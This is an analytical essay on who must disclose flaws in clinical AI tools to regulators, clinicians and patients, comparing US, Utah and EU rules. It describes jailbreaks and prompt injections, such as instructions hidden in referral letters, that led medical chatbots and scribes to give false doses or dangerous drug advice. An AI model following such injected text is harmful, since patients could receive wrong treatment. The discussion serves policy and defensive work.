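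Urgent advice usually fails the fourth test. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when people have no time to think. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace paper. That citation is weak support, but a doctor with two minutes to act can't check much.

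The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. The biggest change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022, according to Cooley, the FDA insisted on more than one. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. That policy covers device requirements in general, so it presumably includes the duty to report flaws. If so, a product can legally be a device while its maker has little reason to fear FDA action for not reporting a flaw.

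### Four products, four answers

A note-writing tool that only records a visit and drafts the entry is probably not a device, because it helps keep patient records. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address such tools. If the maker added a feature that suggested diagnoses, that feature would have to pass the four tests. Device status depends on the maker's intended use, so Mindgard's jailbreak probably didn't turn Heidi's note-writing tool into a device.

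A sepsis alert is the clearest example of clinical AI that counts as a device. At a March 11 briefing for industry, an FDA official's list of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician (transcript in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). On April 30 the agency cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis alert. Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc.* (2026), a copy of the clearance record, shows that the company had tested it on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals.

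The FDA's treatment of slower warnings is less clear. The same official said that the agency may not enforce its rules against a single risk score, and that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device. An alarm is a device, but a company could turn much the same calculation into a score for doctors to consider when they have time. That score may escape enforcement, even though a hidden error could harm patients in either form.

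Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than to professionals, meets the definition of a device. But the FDA also says that its existing policies still apply, including a lenient one for low-risk wellness products. The maker of a general assistant can also argue that it never intended the product for medical use. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, wrote in April that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI model and that companies worked hard to avoid the device label. So although the rule seems to cover medical chatbots, it covered few of them in practice.

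Bressman argues that Doctronic's prescription-renewal system is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. As of April, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in touch with the agency. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval. Bressman thinks this suggests the law is at best unsettled until the bill passes.

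Bressman has the better argument, at least for the pilot's later phases. While a physician reviews every renewal, Doctronic can say its AI only makes recommendations to a professional. Once the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, no professional checks its reasoning, so it is hard to see how the AI could pass the third or fourth test. Utah's agreement doesn't settle the question, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over devices.

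### Duties when the AI is a device

The manufacturer of an AI device has the same basic duties as a pacemaker manufacturer. It must report injuries, certain malfunctions and safety corrections to the FDA. Section 524B and the 30-day and 60-day conditions can also apply to its device's vulnerabilities.

The malfunction rule matters most for clinical AI because it applies even when there is no attacker. A sepsis alert that fails to go off can be a reportable malfunction if a repeat could contribute to a death. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily. But reporting depends on someone connecting the harm to the software, which is hard to do from a single missed case.

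In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends that makers plan for threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. The draft also covers performance drift, in which a model gets less accurate as patients or hospital practices change. It suggests that makers have procedures for telling users what problems they find through monitoring and how they are responding. The user of a sepsis alert is a clinician, so following this advice would not inform patients.

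Updates to an AI model can fix flaws or introduce new ones. A maker can get the FDA's advance approval for a plan of future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, and then make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance on these plans recommends updating the product's labeling to describe each change. A hospital that reads the labeling could learn that the model had changed, but perhaps not that the old version had been making mistakes.

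### What remains when it is not

Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for their health-record software have had to tell users how any predictive tools they supply were developed and tested, and where not to use them. This information could help a hospital judge a sepsis score before relying on it. But it describes the product rather than alerting users to a new flaw, and it doesn't reach patients. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these requirements for AI.

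Privacy law is much stricter about telling patients. If someone gains improper access to identifiable health records, a hospital or insurer generally has to notify each affected person within 60 days of discovering the breach. The hospital or insurer must explain what happened, what information was involved and what the person can do. A contractor, such as the maker of a note-writing tool, must tell the hospital about a breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces a similar rule for many health apps outside the hospital system.

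An American company whose chatbot leaks a patient's questions may have to write to that patient within 60 days, but no comparable rule requires a letter if the chatbot tells the patient to take a dangerous dose. Privacy law shows that Congress and regulators are willing to require direct notice by a deadline, and that companies can comply.

Consumer protection law mostly punishes false claims. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against a company that advertises a level of accuracy it can't support, as Texas did with Pieces Technologies. The company may then promise to tell customers about known risks, but only after an investigation. It is harder to bring such a case against a company that makes no claims about accuracy.

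Newer state laws are about whether patients know they are dealing with AI. Athni describes a Texas law that requires disclosure when AI is used in diagnosis or treatment, and a California law against interfaces that falsely imply a licensed clinician is present. Oregon bars AI from using the title of nurse, and Tennessee bars it from posing as a mental health professional. These laws may make people more careful, but a user who knows that a chatbot is a machine can still be unaware that researchers have found a way to corrupt its advice.

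Lawsuits are another incentive to warn users, since a company that hid a known danger may have to pay for the harm. Terms of service can weaken this incentive by limiting damages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic's terms limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed that the limit not apply to renewals in the pilot.

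### What Utah's agreements require

Utah's pilots are a chance to write disclosure duties from scratch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires Doctronic to tell each patient four things before a renewal:

- the company's name and contact details;
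- that the patient is dealing with generative AI;
- how the company will use and share the patient's data;
- how to complain to the state.

The patient has to acknowledge these before continuing. None of them concerns known flaws, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to contact patients later if Doctronic discovers one. Pharmacists are told that a renewal came from an AI system, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to tell them about flaws either.

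Doctronic has to tell the state more. It files monthly reports with approval rates, physicians' observations and a sample of cases. It must also report any complaint, and any adverse health outcome from a renewal that it learns of. The agreement requires the company to keep its security up to date against new vulnerabilities, but doesn't list them among the things it must report. A flaw that a researcher demonstrated without hurting anyone could go unreported unless the office asked about it.

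The agreement also covers only the renewal service, not the rest of Doctronic's website. Mindgard had jailbroken the public chatbot, so the agreement did not clearly require Doctronic to tell the state about the jailbreak.

The terms are stricter for pilots in which AI starts a new treatment, such as Nolla Health's. Companies in those pilots must tell state regulators about any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Any such event also pauses the AI's independent decisions, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This is a strong compensating control because it protects the next patient even if nobody has worked out what went wrong. But the office's description doesn't mention telling patients who have already received a prescription, and a jailbreak that harmed no one may not count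 as a critical failure.

Utah could close this gap without a new law. The Utah Legislature (2024) told the office to make rules on what participants must disclose to consumers, and the office says each agreement must spell out those disclosures. The office could add a duty to tell patients about serious flaws the next time it signs or extends an agreement.

### Europe's wider definition of a user

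The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, treatment or certain other medical purposes. Unlike American law, it does not exempt software whose advice a clinician can check, so more decision-support software counts as a device in the EU. A tool that only transcribes a consultation can still fall outside the regulation.

A maker must report a serious incident to the national regulator within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. If the maker takes action in the field to reduce the risk of a serious incident, it must also send users a field safety notice without delay.

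The regulation defines a user as any health professional or lay person who uses the device. The maker must therefore get the notice to a patient who consults a symptom-checking chatbot, but not to a patient whose hospital runs a sepsis alert, because the clinicians are the ones who use it. The duty applies only if the maker judges the risk to be serious, so a company that fixes a jailbreak it considers harmless doesn't have to tell anyone under this rule.

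The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents to national authorities, but for AI that is already a medical device, this covers only violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Injuries are still reported under the medical device rules. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements for such devices do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028.

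Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These can include serious harm to someone's health, so a maker might have to report that its model contributed to a death through another company's medical product. The Act doesn't require the maker to tell the patients who use that product.

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that they learn an attacker is exploiting. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. They must also tell the affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. But the Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation. It could apply to a note-writing app that is not a medical device and that doctors install on their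 phones, though it generally doesn't cover a tool that exists only as a website.

Even for an app within its scope, the Act is about malicious attacks. The duty would not apply to a note-writing app that transcribes doses incorrectly, or to a vulnerability that only a well-meaning researcher had demonstrated. If patients' data leaked, the EU's general privacy law would apply instead. In most cases the company would have to notify the authority within 72 hours, and it would also have to tell the people affected if the risk to them was high.

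### Where nobody has to tell the patient

The table shows the duties that apply to some typical flaws. "Nobody" means that none of the rules described here requires a notice, although a contract might. Doctors may also have a professional duty to tell patients about an error that has already harmed them.

| Flaw | Who must tell a regulator? | Who must tell the clinician or hospital? | Who must tell the patient? |
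|---|---|---|---|
| US: a sepsis alert misses cases | The maker, if the error could contribute to death or serious injury | The maker, if the FDA orders it; otherwise usually by voluntary recall | Nobody, unless the FDA orders it |
| US: a note-writing tool records wrong doses | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| US: a patient chatbot gives dangerous advice | The maker, if the chatbot is a device and the FDA enforces the rules | Not applicable | Nobody, unless the FDA orders it |
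| Utah: Doctronic's AI renews a drug it should not have | Doctronic, if it learns of a complaint or harm | Nobody | Nobody |
| US: a product leaks identifiable health records | The hospital or app company | The contractor, if it caused the leak | The hospital or app company |
| EU: a sepsis alert needs a correction to prevent serious harm | The maker | The maker | Nobody |
| EU: a chatbot that is a device needs such a correction | The maker | Not applicable | The maker |
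| EU: an attacker exploits an installed app that is not a device | The maker | The maker, if clinicians use the app | The maker, if patients use the app |

The gap in disclosure rules is largest for the note-writing tool. Its mistakes go into the patient's permanent file, where other doctors may rely on them for years, but in the United States its maker may not have to tell even the hospital about a flaw. The main safeguard is the clinician who signs each note, and nobody has to tell that clinician which errors to look for.

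### What the laboratories promise voluntarily

The large AI companies have policies for receiving reports about flaws, and some pay for them through bug bounties. These programs began in ordinary software security, and they tend to treat security breaches separately from bad answers. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers and asked people to report those through a separate form. Google also excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounty rules of October 2025. It offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for the most serious attacks, such as making an AI system take an unauthorized action on someone's account.

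Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks, and in August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden topics. The offer covered high-risk areas such as biological weapons and did not focus on medical advice. A prompt injection that led a model to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, might not earn a reward under any of these programs, because the harm comes from what the model tells the patient.

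The companies have a practical reason for the distinction. A stolen password file usually has a definite cause that engineers can remove, while users can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so paying for each version would be expensive. That justifies limiting rewards, but it is a poor reason to keep no public record of a flaw that could injure someone.

These policies also cover only dealings between the company and the person who reports a flaw. They explain how to submit a report and what a researcher may test, but they don't commit the company to telling the businesses that have built products on its model, let alone those businesses' patients.

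Public catalogues make a similar distinction. The main one, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each listed vulnerability a number that security teams can look up. It includes some prompt injections, such as an entry Microsoft published in June 2025 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let a malicious email extract a company's data. But it seldom lists systematic medical errors or jailbreaks that only make a model produce text it shouldn't, so a hospital that checks the catalogue every day could miss the flaws most likely to mislead its doctors.

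### A standard report for AI flaws

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a way around this division in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted AI companies to accept reports of many more kinds of flaws, including safety problems and other unwanted effects that don't involve a break-in. A jailbreak, an injected instruction and a consistently misheard dose could all qualify.

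Under the proposal, people who find a flaw would report it on a standard form that records which system and version they tested, how to reproduce the problem, which policy it violates, and how common and serious it seems. Companies would run disclosure programs that cover all such flaws and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow reasonable rules. A coordination center would pass each report to everyone it concerned, because the same flaw often affects models from several suppliers and the products built on them.

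The coordination center would help clinical AI the most. Lee and colleagues could have sent it a single report about their prompt injections, and the center could have alerted all three model suppliers and then the companies that use their models in medical products. A form that records the model version would also let a hospital check whether its product was affected, if the hospital knew which model the product used.

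A center that collected working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and trivial reports could overwhelm it. Under the proposal, the center would sort reports by severity and withhold sensitive details for a time, much as coordinated disclosure does now. Voluntary membership is a harder problem, because a company that fears lawsuits may not want a detailed account of how its product can hurt people.

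The form is also written for engineers. A deployer could learn from it that a particular version gives unsafe drug advice in a certain share of tests, but not which patients received that advice or what they should do about it. Only the deployer or the clinic would have the records to find those patients, and in most of the cases in the table, neither has to look for them.

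## Which of the device norms carry over to clinical AI?

A company that wants to warn people about a flaw in its clinical AI, even when no law requires it, could borrow from the notices on heart implants and from the FDA's 2021 advice on writing them. Leaving timing aside, that practice has seven norms. All suit clinical AI in some form, but most need changes.

| Norm | For a heart implant | For clinical AI |
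|---|---|---|
| Identify the people affected | Trace the device to a patient | Trace what the AI wrote or advised to a patient |
| Name the product and version | Give the model name | Give the product, the AI model behind it and the dates |
| State the action, or say there is none | Keep the monitor plugged in; get the update | Check what the AI has already written or advised |
| Weigh benefit against risk | Giving up the device is usually the greater danger | The balance varies, and many patients can do without the AI |
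| Admit what is unknown | Write "no known exploits" | Say whether anyone has searched the logs |
| Go through the clinician | This is the usual route | This works for notes and alerts, but not for public chatbots |
| Report when the fix is in | Say that the update is ready | Say what the fix blocks, and correct old records separately |

### Finding the people affected

An implant maker can usually find out who has a device but not whether anyone has attacked it. The supplier of a clinical AI model may often not know who the patients are, but someone involved in supplying or using the system may have a record of what it read and wrote, which could help show whether it was attacked.

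The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a case in which such a record identified every patient affected. A doctor had left a hospital but still had a meeting about liver patients in their calendar, so the doctor's AI note-taker joined it, recorded the discussion and emailed everyone a transcript. This breached the patients' privacy, but the transcript also showed which seven patients the staff had discussed and what they had said about each.

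A label in the patient's file can also help. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He asked for his full records and found an entry marked "generated by Annie AI", a tool that summarizes documents for doctors' practices. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the entry recorded diabetes, probable heart disease and a list of medicines. The label showed him where the mistake came from, and the practice could have searched other patients' files for it.

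Logs can't always be traced to a person. The conversations that Madrid-García and Rujas found exposed had no direct identifiers. Storing names with them would have made it easier to notify the people affected, but it would also have made the leak much worse. For a tool that writes in medical files, keeping traceable records is worth the risk, because the file identifies the patient anyway.

### When the clinician is the wrong messenger

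Telling patients through their clinician makes sense for a note-writing tool, because the clinician knows the patient and can correct the file. But the clinician has also approved the note and may be embarrassed by the mistake. In the Annie case, a health service representative blamed a one-off human error, saying a member of staff had spotted the false summary, become distracted and saved the wrong version. That may have happened, but another health service worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. A clinic that blames one distracted employee is likely to correct only that file. It should also tell the maker, which may be the only party to hear that many other clinics have had the same problem.

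Public chatbots have no clinician to pass on a warning. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Digital Health Insights. Warnings to these users have to appear in the product or go to their accounts. Text messages are another possibility, but the FDA cautions that safety texts could get people used to the kind of message scammers send, and suggests including a reminder not to share personal information by text.

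### Which product, which model, which week?

A patient with an implant can keep a note of its model, but few patients could say which AI wrote their clinic letter. Even the product's name may not identify the AI model behind it. The chatbot in Madrid-García and Rujas's study had one active model and six on standby, so its developers could probably have switched models without patients noticing. A notice should therefore give the model version and the dates it was in use. Dates help even if the version stayed the same, because a model can perform worse when demand is heavy.

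The same weakness can also affect many products. Pennic (2026), in *Mount Sinai Study*, reports that researchers tested nine leading language models with more than a million prompts. The models often repeated false medical claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes, such as advice that patients with bleeding should drink cold milk. Any clinical product built on one of those models might do the same unless its deployer has added a check.

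The FDA already separates warnings about a particular device from warnings about software or hardware that many devices share, a distinction that also suits flaws in AI models. A model's supplier could warn its deployers of a flaw, and each deployer could then tell its clinics which products and versions have it. Without the second message, a hospital might read that a model is unsafe and not know whether it uses that model.

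Sometimes one company can reach most of the people concerned. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025, found that 141 of them used AI scribes, which are note-writing tools. Of those 141, 86% used Heidi, so its maker could have reached most of them with a single message.

### The repair leaves the old notes behind

A company can change an AI service on its own servers, as Heidi Health did after Mindgard's jailbreak in February 2026, so no patient has to visit a clinic or accept a small chance that an update will cause a malfunction.

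Patients may need to know about a flaw and act on it even after the AI is repaired, because the repair does not correct what the AI has already written in their records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England who read in an AI-written note that they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the tool had left out "null". Another tool recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

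The most useful advice to patients is therefore to check old notes and letters. They can compare the listed medicines with what they take, look for diagnoses they don't recognize and ask the clinic to correct any mistakes. If the clinic has already checked the file, the notice can say that the patient doesn't need to do anything.

### Is the patient better off without the AI?

The most important message to implant patients was to keep the device, because giving it up could kill them. A patient who distrusts a note-writing tool can ask the doctor to turn it off and lose very little. But a notice shouldn't imply that notes written without AI are free of errors. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, a 2026 report by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, found it unclear whether the tools make more mistakes than clinicians do. It also cites a study of nine London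 services in which the tools shortened appointments and gave doctors more time to interact with patients. In the survey of family doctors, 55% of those who used the tools thought the AI's notes were better than standard ones.

Prescription renewal is more like the implant case. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told MedCity News that people die every year because they can't get their medications. A notice about a flaw in a renewal system could do more harm than the flaw if it led patients to stop taking a drug they needed. The notice would have to tell patients near the top to keep taking their medicine and explain how to get a renewal from a person.

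### Saying what is unknown, and what "fixed" means

An AI company may be able to say more than the FDA's "no known exploits", because it can search its logs. A hospital would learn much more from "We searched every conversation since March and found two that used this method". If the company kept no logs, or hasn't looked, it should say so. Searching patients' conversations intrudes on their privacy, but software can look for a known pattern without a person reading every conversation.

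Companies should be more cautious when they announce a fix. Mindgard confirmed that Heidi's new safeguards stopped the jailbreak it had reported, but this shows little about whether they would stop another. Attackers can reword a request, and the refined injection that Lee and colleagues tried in October 2025 worked on three leading models. To be truthful, a company that has repaired a jailbreak should say that it has blocked the reported method, that other wording may still work and that clinicians should keep checking doses.

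Limits outside the model can be more dependable. Doctronic says, for example, that separate software controls what the Utah pilot can renew. A company with such a limit should describe it in the notice, so that clinicians know which errors it prevents and which they still have to catch.

### A user jailbreaks a private session

If a patient persuades a chatbot to recommend an absurd dose in a conversation nobody else sees, only that patient, who exploited the flaw, could act on the answer. Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, made a similar argument about his company's tool.

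The deployer needs to know about this jailbreak, and so does the model supplier if the weakness is in the model. The notice they receive should identify the version and the kind of answer the jailbreak produced, so that they can test a repair. Other patients don't need a letter, because they would be at risk only if they used the jailbreak themselves. There is also no reason to trace past patients unless the conversation left something behind, such as a summary for a doctor or a request for a prescription.

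The situation is different if the user is a clinician, because a doctor who jailbreaks a note-writing tool to get a diagnosis puts at risk a patient who had no part in the decision. Jim Nightingale, who wrote up the Heidi test for Mindgard, argued that doctors may trust such a tool because their hospital approved it, and may start using it for diagnosis without realizing that they have gone beyond its intended use. The hospital should tell its staff that the tool is not for diagnosis and that its safeguard against diagnosing has failed at least once. If the hospital finds in the logs that someone used the tool this way, it should review those patients' care and tell anyone whose treatment may have changed as a result.

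### Injected text changes a note

Suppose someone hides an instruction in a referral letter. The clinic's AI summarizes the letter and adds a false dose, and the doctor relies on the summary. Neither the doctor nor the patient has tried to manipulate anything.

SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* reports that most of Mindgard's manipulations of Doctronic lasted only for the session. The exception was the note with the false OxyContin dose, which could reach a clinician. When false text can leave the conversation and enter someone's care, the problem no longer concerns only the user.

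Clinicians who use the tool need a notice even if only a researcher has demonstrated the flaw, because they can protect patients by checking. A notice might read: "Summaries of outside letters from March 3 to March 10 may contain doses that are not in the original. Check the letter before you prescribe." It need not include the hidden instruction, which would mainly help imitators.

Patients need a notice if there is evidence that someone altered a real note. The deployer should search its logs for the hidden instruction and list every note it reached, and the clinics should then review the affected patients' treatment. The letter to each patient should explain what the false entry was, whether anyone acted on it, what the clinic has corrected and what to do if the patient has taken the wrong dose. But if the researchers used only test accounts and a search of the logs finds no other cases,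 a letter would alarm patients about notes that nobody had changed.

The correction also has to reach everyone who received the error. In the Annie case, which involved no attacker, the false diabetes diagnosis apparently led a separate screening service to write to the patient. By the time a clinic corrects a note, a pharmacy or another hospital may already have a copy of the uncorrected version.

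### A model keeps failing one group

The third case involves no attacker. Suppose a note-writing tool often mishears patients with a particular regional accent. Patients told Healthwatch England they worried about this, and about how the tools would cope with people who have speech differences or speak English as a second language. One person with a communication disability found that AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say. These accounts don't show that any tool regularly fails a particular group, but American hospitals have already had to trace patients after a similar error in a formula for kidney function.

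The formula took race into account in a way that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed their referral for a transplant (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It was an ordinary equation rather than AI, and doctors were using it as intended. The national transplant network (OPTN) stopped its use and then ordered hospitals to look for patients the formula had already held back.

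The order took effect in January 2023 and gave transplant programs a year to comply, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, which ran the transplant network. Programs had to search their waiting lists for affected Black patients and apply to have the lost time credited to them. They also had to notify everyone on their lists before and after the search, and confirm in writing that they had done so. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a file of current Black candidates that the network supplied to help programs.

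HealthDay reports that 21,119 people had received credit by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The study behind these figures linked the policy to a higher transplant rate among Black patients. If the network had changed the formula only for future tests, the people already delayed would have stayed too far down the list.

Tracing didn't help everyone. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one center who were eligible for a correction. Only 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died. A clinic that deletes an AI tool's recordings once the doctor signs the note could have a similar problem, because it could find out which patients the tool had recorded but not what they had said.

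Accent would be harder to trace than race because medical files seldom record it, so the clinic would probably have to write to every patient whose visits the tool had recorded during the period. The notice should describe which patients' speech the tool most often got wrong and give an example of the mistake. It should also offer a staff review to anyone who would struggle to check the notes alone. The clinic could write again afterwards, as the transplant programs had to, to tell people the result even if the review found nothing.

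A single mailing may not be enough, because new patients can arrive with old errors in their files. OPTN therefore kept the duty to notify and check newly registered kidney patients after the first deadline. In June 2025 it approved wording that more explicitly requires programs to notify all kidney candidates about their eligibility for a correction (OPTN (2025)). To do the same for an AI tool, a clinic that receives a patient's old notes would need to know which tool wrote them.

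### Does a known weakness need an announcement?

Doctronic's founders said that Mindgard had found no new risks, only what one of them, Matt Pavelle, called "a known property" of language models. Welsh said much the same about Heidi. They could argue that if users can jailbreak every language model, announcing a jailbreak of one product tells nobody anything new. It also makes that product look worse than its competitors, which may have the same weakness.

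This is partly right, since the weakness is common to the industry. But Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, noted that it matters far more in a medical chatbot than in one that answers questions about a database of music records. Welsh's claim that the jailbreak was not a vulnerability also fits poorly with Heidi Health's own disclosure policy, dated March 2026, which treats AI vulnerabilities as "first-class security issues" (Heidi Health, 2026). The company invites reports of jailbreaks that could matter in a clinical setting and asks researchers to describe the possible harm, such as a clinician prescribing on the basis of a made-up output. The policy does not commit the company to telling clinicians or patients.

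Another problem with the objection is that a general warning differs from a notice about a specific failure. NHS England warns patients that AI-written notes "might sometimes contain errors" and that staff must check them. This warning is useful before a patient's first appointment with a note-writing tool. Tully and colleagues similarly wanted patients to hear about security risks before they agreed to use a connected device. But a patient can't learn from a general warning that a particular letter names the wrong drug.

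A patient's consent doesn't fill that gap. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a woman who had agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter. If the clinic or maker had known about the error, only a specific notice could have spared her from finding it herself.

Part of the objection still holds, since patients don't need a letter each time a researcher gets another chatbot to give a foolish answer. A plain general warning is enough if the answer stays in the user's own session, but not if the flaw could change a medical record or someone's treatment, or if the company has told its customers that such a thing can't happen.

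A specific notice can also avoid suggesting that competing products are safe. The FDA's sample notice about a fictional insulin pump gives instructions to owners of the affected brand, then precautions for everyone with an insulin pump. A notice about one AI tool could likewise end with a request that users of any such tool check names and doses.

### Too many notices, and patients who never knew

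According to Green, Welsh also warned that if researchers overstate their findings, the public can no longer tell real incidents from noise. His concern about volume is reasonable, although a company's head of security has an obvious interest in fewer announcements. In the survey of family doctors, 45 of the 141 users saw errors often or always, and 20 of them reported errors with significant or critical implications. If every mistake produced a message, doctors would soon stop reading the messages.

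The threshold for disclosing a flaw should depend on what the reader can do about it. Clinicians should hear about any flaw that a specific check could catch, even if nobody has been hurt. Patients should hear if they need to act, or if the flaw may already have affected their records or treatment. Other flaws can go on a public page for hospitals and others to consult. Minor errors may still deserve a notice if they keep happening to the same group of patients, since a doctor who sees only a few of them could easily miss the pattern.

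Some patients would first learn from such a notice that their doctor had used AI, and a letter about an error is a bad way to find out. In a poll of 4,039 adults commissioned by Healthwatch England in April 2026, nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a note-writing tool. Many of their doctors probably weren't using one, since only 14% of the family doctors surveyed in August 2025 did. But some patients found out by chance, and one of them felt "violated".

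In the same poll, 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about the tool and ask for consent before using it. Under national guidance in England, staff should tell patients at the start of the session but do not have to obtain opt-in consent. Healthwatch England recommends telling people when they book the appointment and giving them a contact for errors they later find in their records. With that information and a label on each AI-written note, a patient who received a notice would know which notes to check and whom to call.

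## How soon should users of clinical AI be told?

A device maker that wants to avoid filing a report with the FDA has 30 days to tell users about an uncontrolled risk and 60 days to distribute a fix. Security researchers traditionally give companies 90 days before publishing what they found. These periods were not designed for clinical AI products that a company can repair overnight, or that may already have written errors into thousands of medical records.

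### What the device deadlines take for granted

The FDA's limits cover all kinds of medical devices. A wait of a month or two is easier to accept for a heart implant because the fix is slow, the patient may have to visit a clinic for it, the maker can count the devices, and an attacker using the radio link has to be near the patient. Clinical AI differs on each point, but not every difference is a reason for a shorter wait.

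Repairs to clinical AI can be much faster. Mindgard confirmed Heidi Health's fix six days after sending the company the details of a jailbreak. A company that can repair a flaw that quickly shouldn't be given sixty days. But Mindgard accepts in its disclosure policy that some AI flaws can be fixed only by retraining the model, and it will consider allowing more time if the company protects users with filters in the meantime.

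One reason to tell pacemaker patients quickly was that they had to know about the update to get it. That reason doesn't apply to users of clinical AI, who get the repaired version automatically. But the AI can keep making errors until it is repaired. Suppose a note-writing tool produces 2,000 notes a day and gets the dose wrong in one of every 500. Each day of delay adds four wrong doses, so a 30-day wait adds 120. Clinicians who know about the problem can catch some of these, so they need to hear sooner than the device deadline would require.

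Abbott knew that 465,000 pacemakers were affected before it wrote to anyone, but an AI deployer may have to search its logs for weeks to learn whose notes a flaw has changed. That is a fair reason to send personal letters later, but the deployer can send account holders a general message at once. Doctronic's terms, for example, require an account with up-to-date details for some of its services, so it should be able to reach those users directly.

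Anyone with an internet connection can type a jailbreak into a public chatbot, so the maker has to act faster than if attackers had to be nearby. It also has more reason to keep the method secret until the repair is ready. Keeping a systematic error secret protects nobody, because there is no attacker to hide it from.

### If the device deadlines had applied to Doctronic

Nobody has shown that the FDA's time limits applied to Doctronic, but a hypothetical count can start on January 23, 2026, when the company received Mindgard's findings.

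| Day | Date in 2026 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 23 | Doctronic receives the findings |
| 30 | February 22 | FDA limit for telling users |
| 39 | March 3 | Date on Mindgard's post |
| 40 | March 4 | Axios reports the findings |
| 60 | March 24 | FDA limit for distributing a fix |
| 90 | April 23 | Deadline in the overview of Mindgard's policy |

Under the 30-day limit, Doctronic's users would have heard from the company at least nine days before Mindgard published, whether or not a fix was ready.

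Doctronic could have used the notice to describe its safeguards, including the physician review and the ban on controlled substances that its co-founder later described to Axios. If these safeguards were already in place in February, users could have read about them then, together with the flaw, instead of having to find them in a news story about researchers tricking a bot.

The 60-day limit would have mattered less, since the news came out three weeks before it.

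### Mindgard's 90 days, or 30

Mindgard's policy gives companies two conflicting deadlines. The overview allows 90 days from the first attempts at private disclosure, but under a later clause Mindgard publishes 30 days after its initial report. Mindgard published its Doctronic findings 39 days after reporting them, which was nine days later than the clause specifies but 51 days before the overview's deadline.

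Mindgard's policy also allows extensions, generally of up to 30 days, if a company shows real progress, such as a patch ready to test. If a company hasn't acknowledged the report after at least three attempts over 30 days or more, Mindgard treats the company as unresponsive and moves toward publication. Doctronic doesn't fit that description well, because an employee replied on the first day.

Mindgard could more plausibly argue that a false dose in a doctor's briefing was a severe safety risk. But for such risks the policy provides for faster notification or limited defensive advice, which is much less than a full account of the method. The policy also lets Mindgard change the timeline at its own discretion, which covers what it did but makes it hard for a company to rely on either deadline.

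### Researchers are shortening their own deadlines

The 90-day practice comes from ordinary software security. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, popularized it. The practice is based on the assumption that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. Himanshu Anand, a security expert quoted in the article, argues that this is no longer true.

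Language model researchers have adopted similar waiting periods. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication. In *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of nine commercial models, researchers reported the most serious flaws to the makers within 48 hours and then waited 90 days before publishing.

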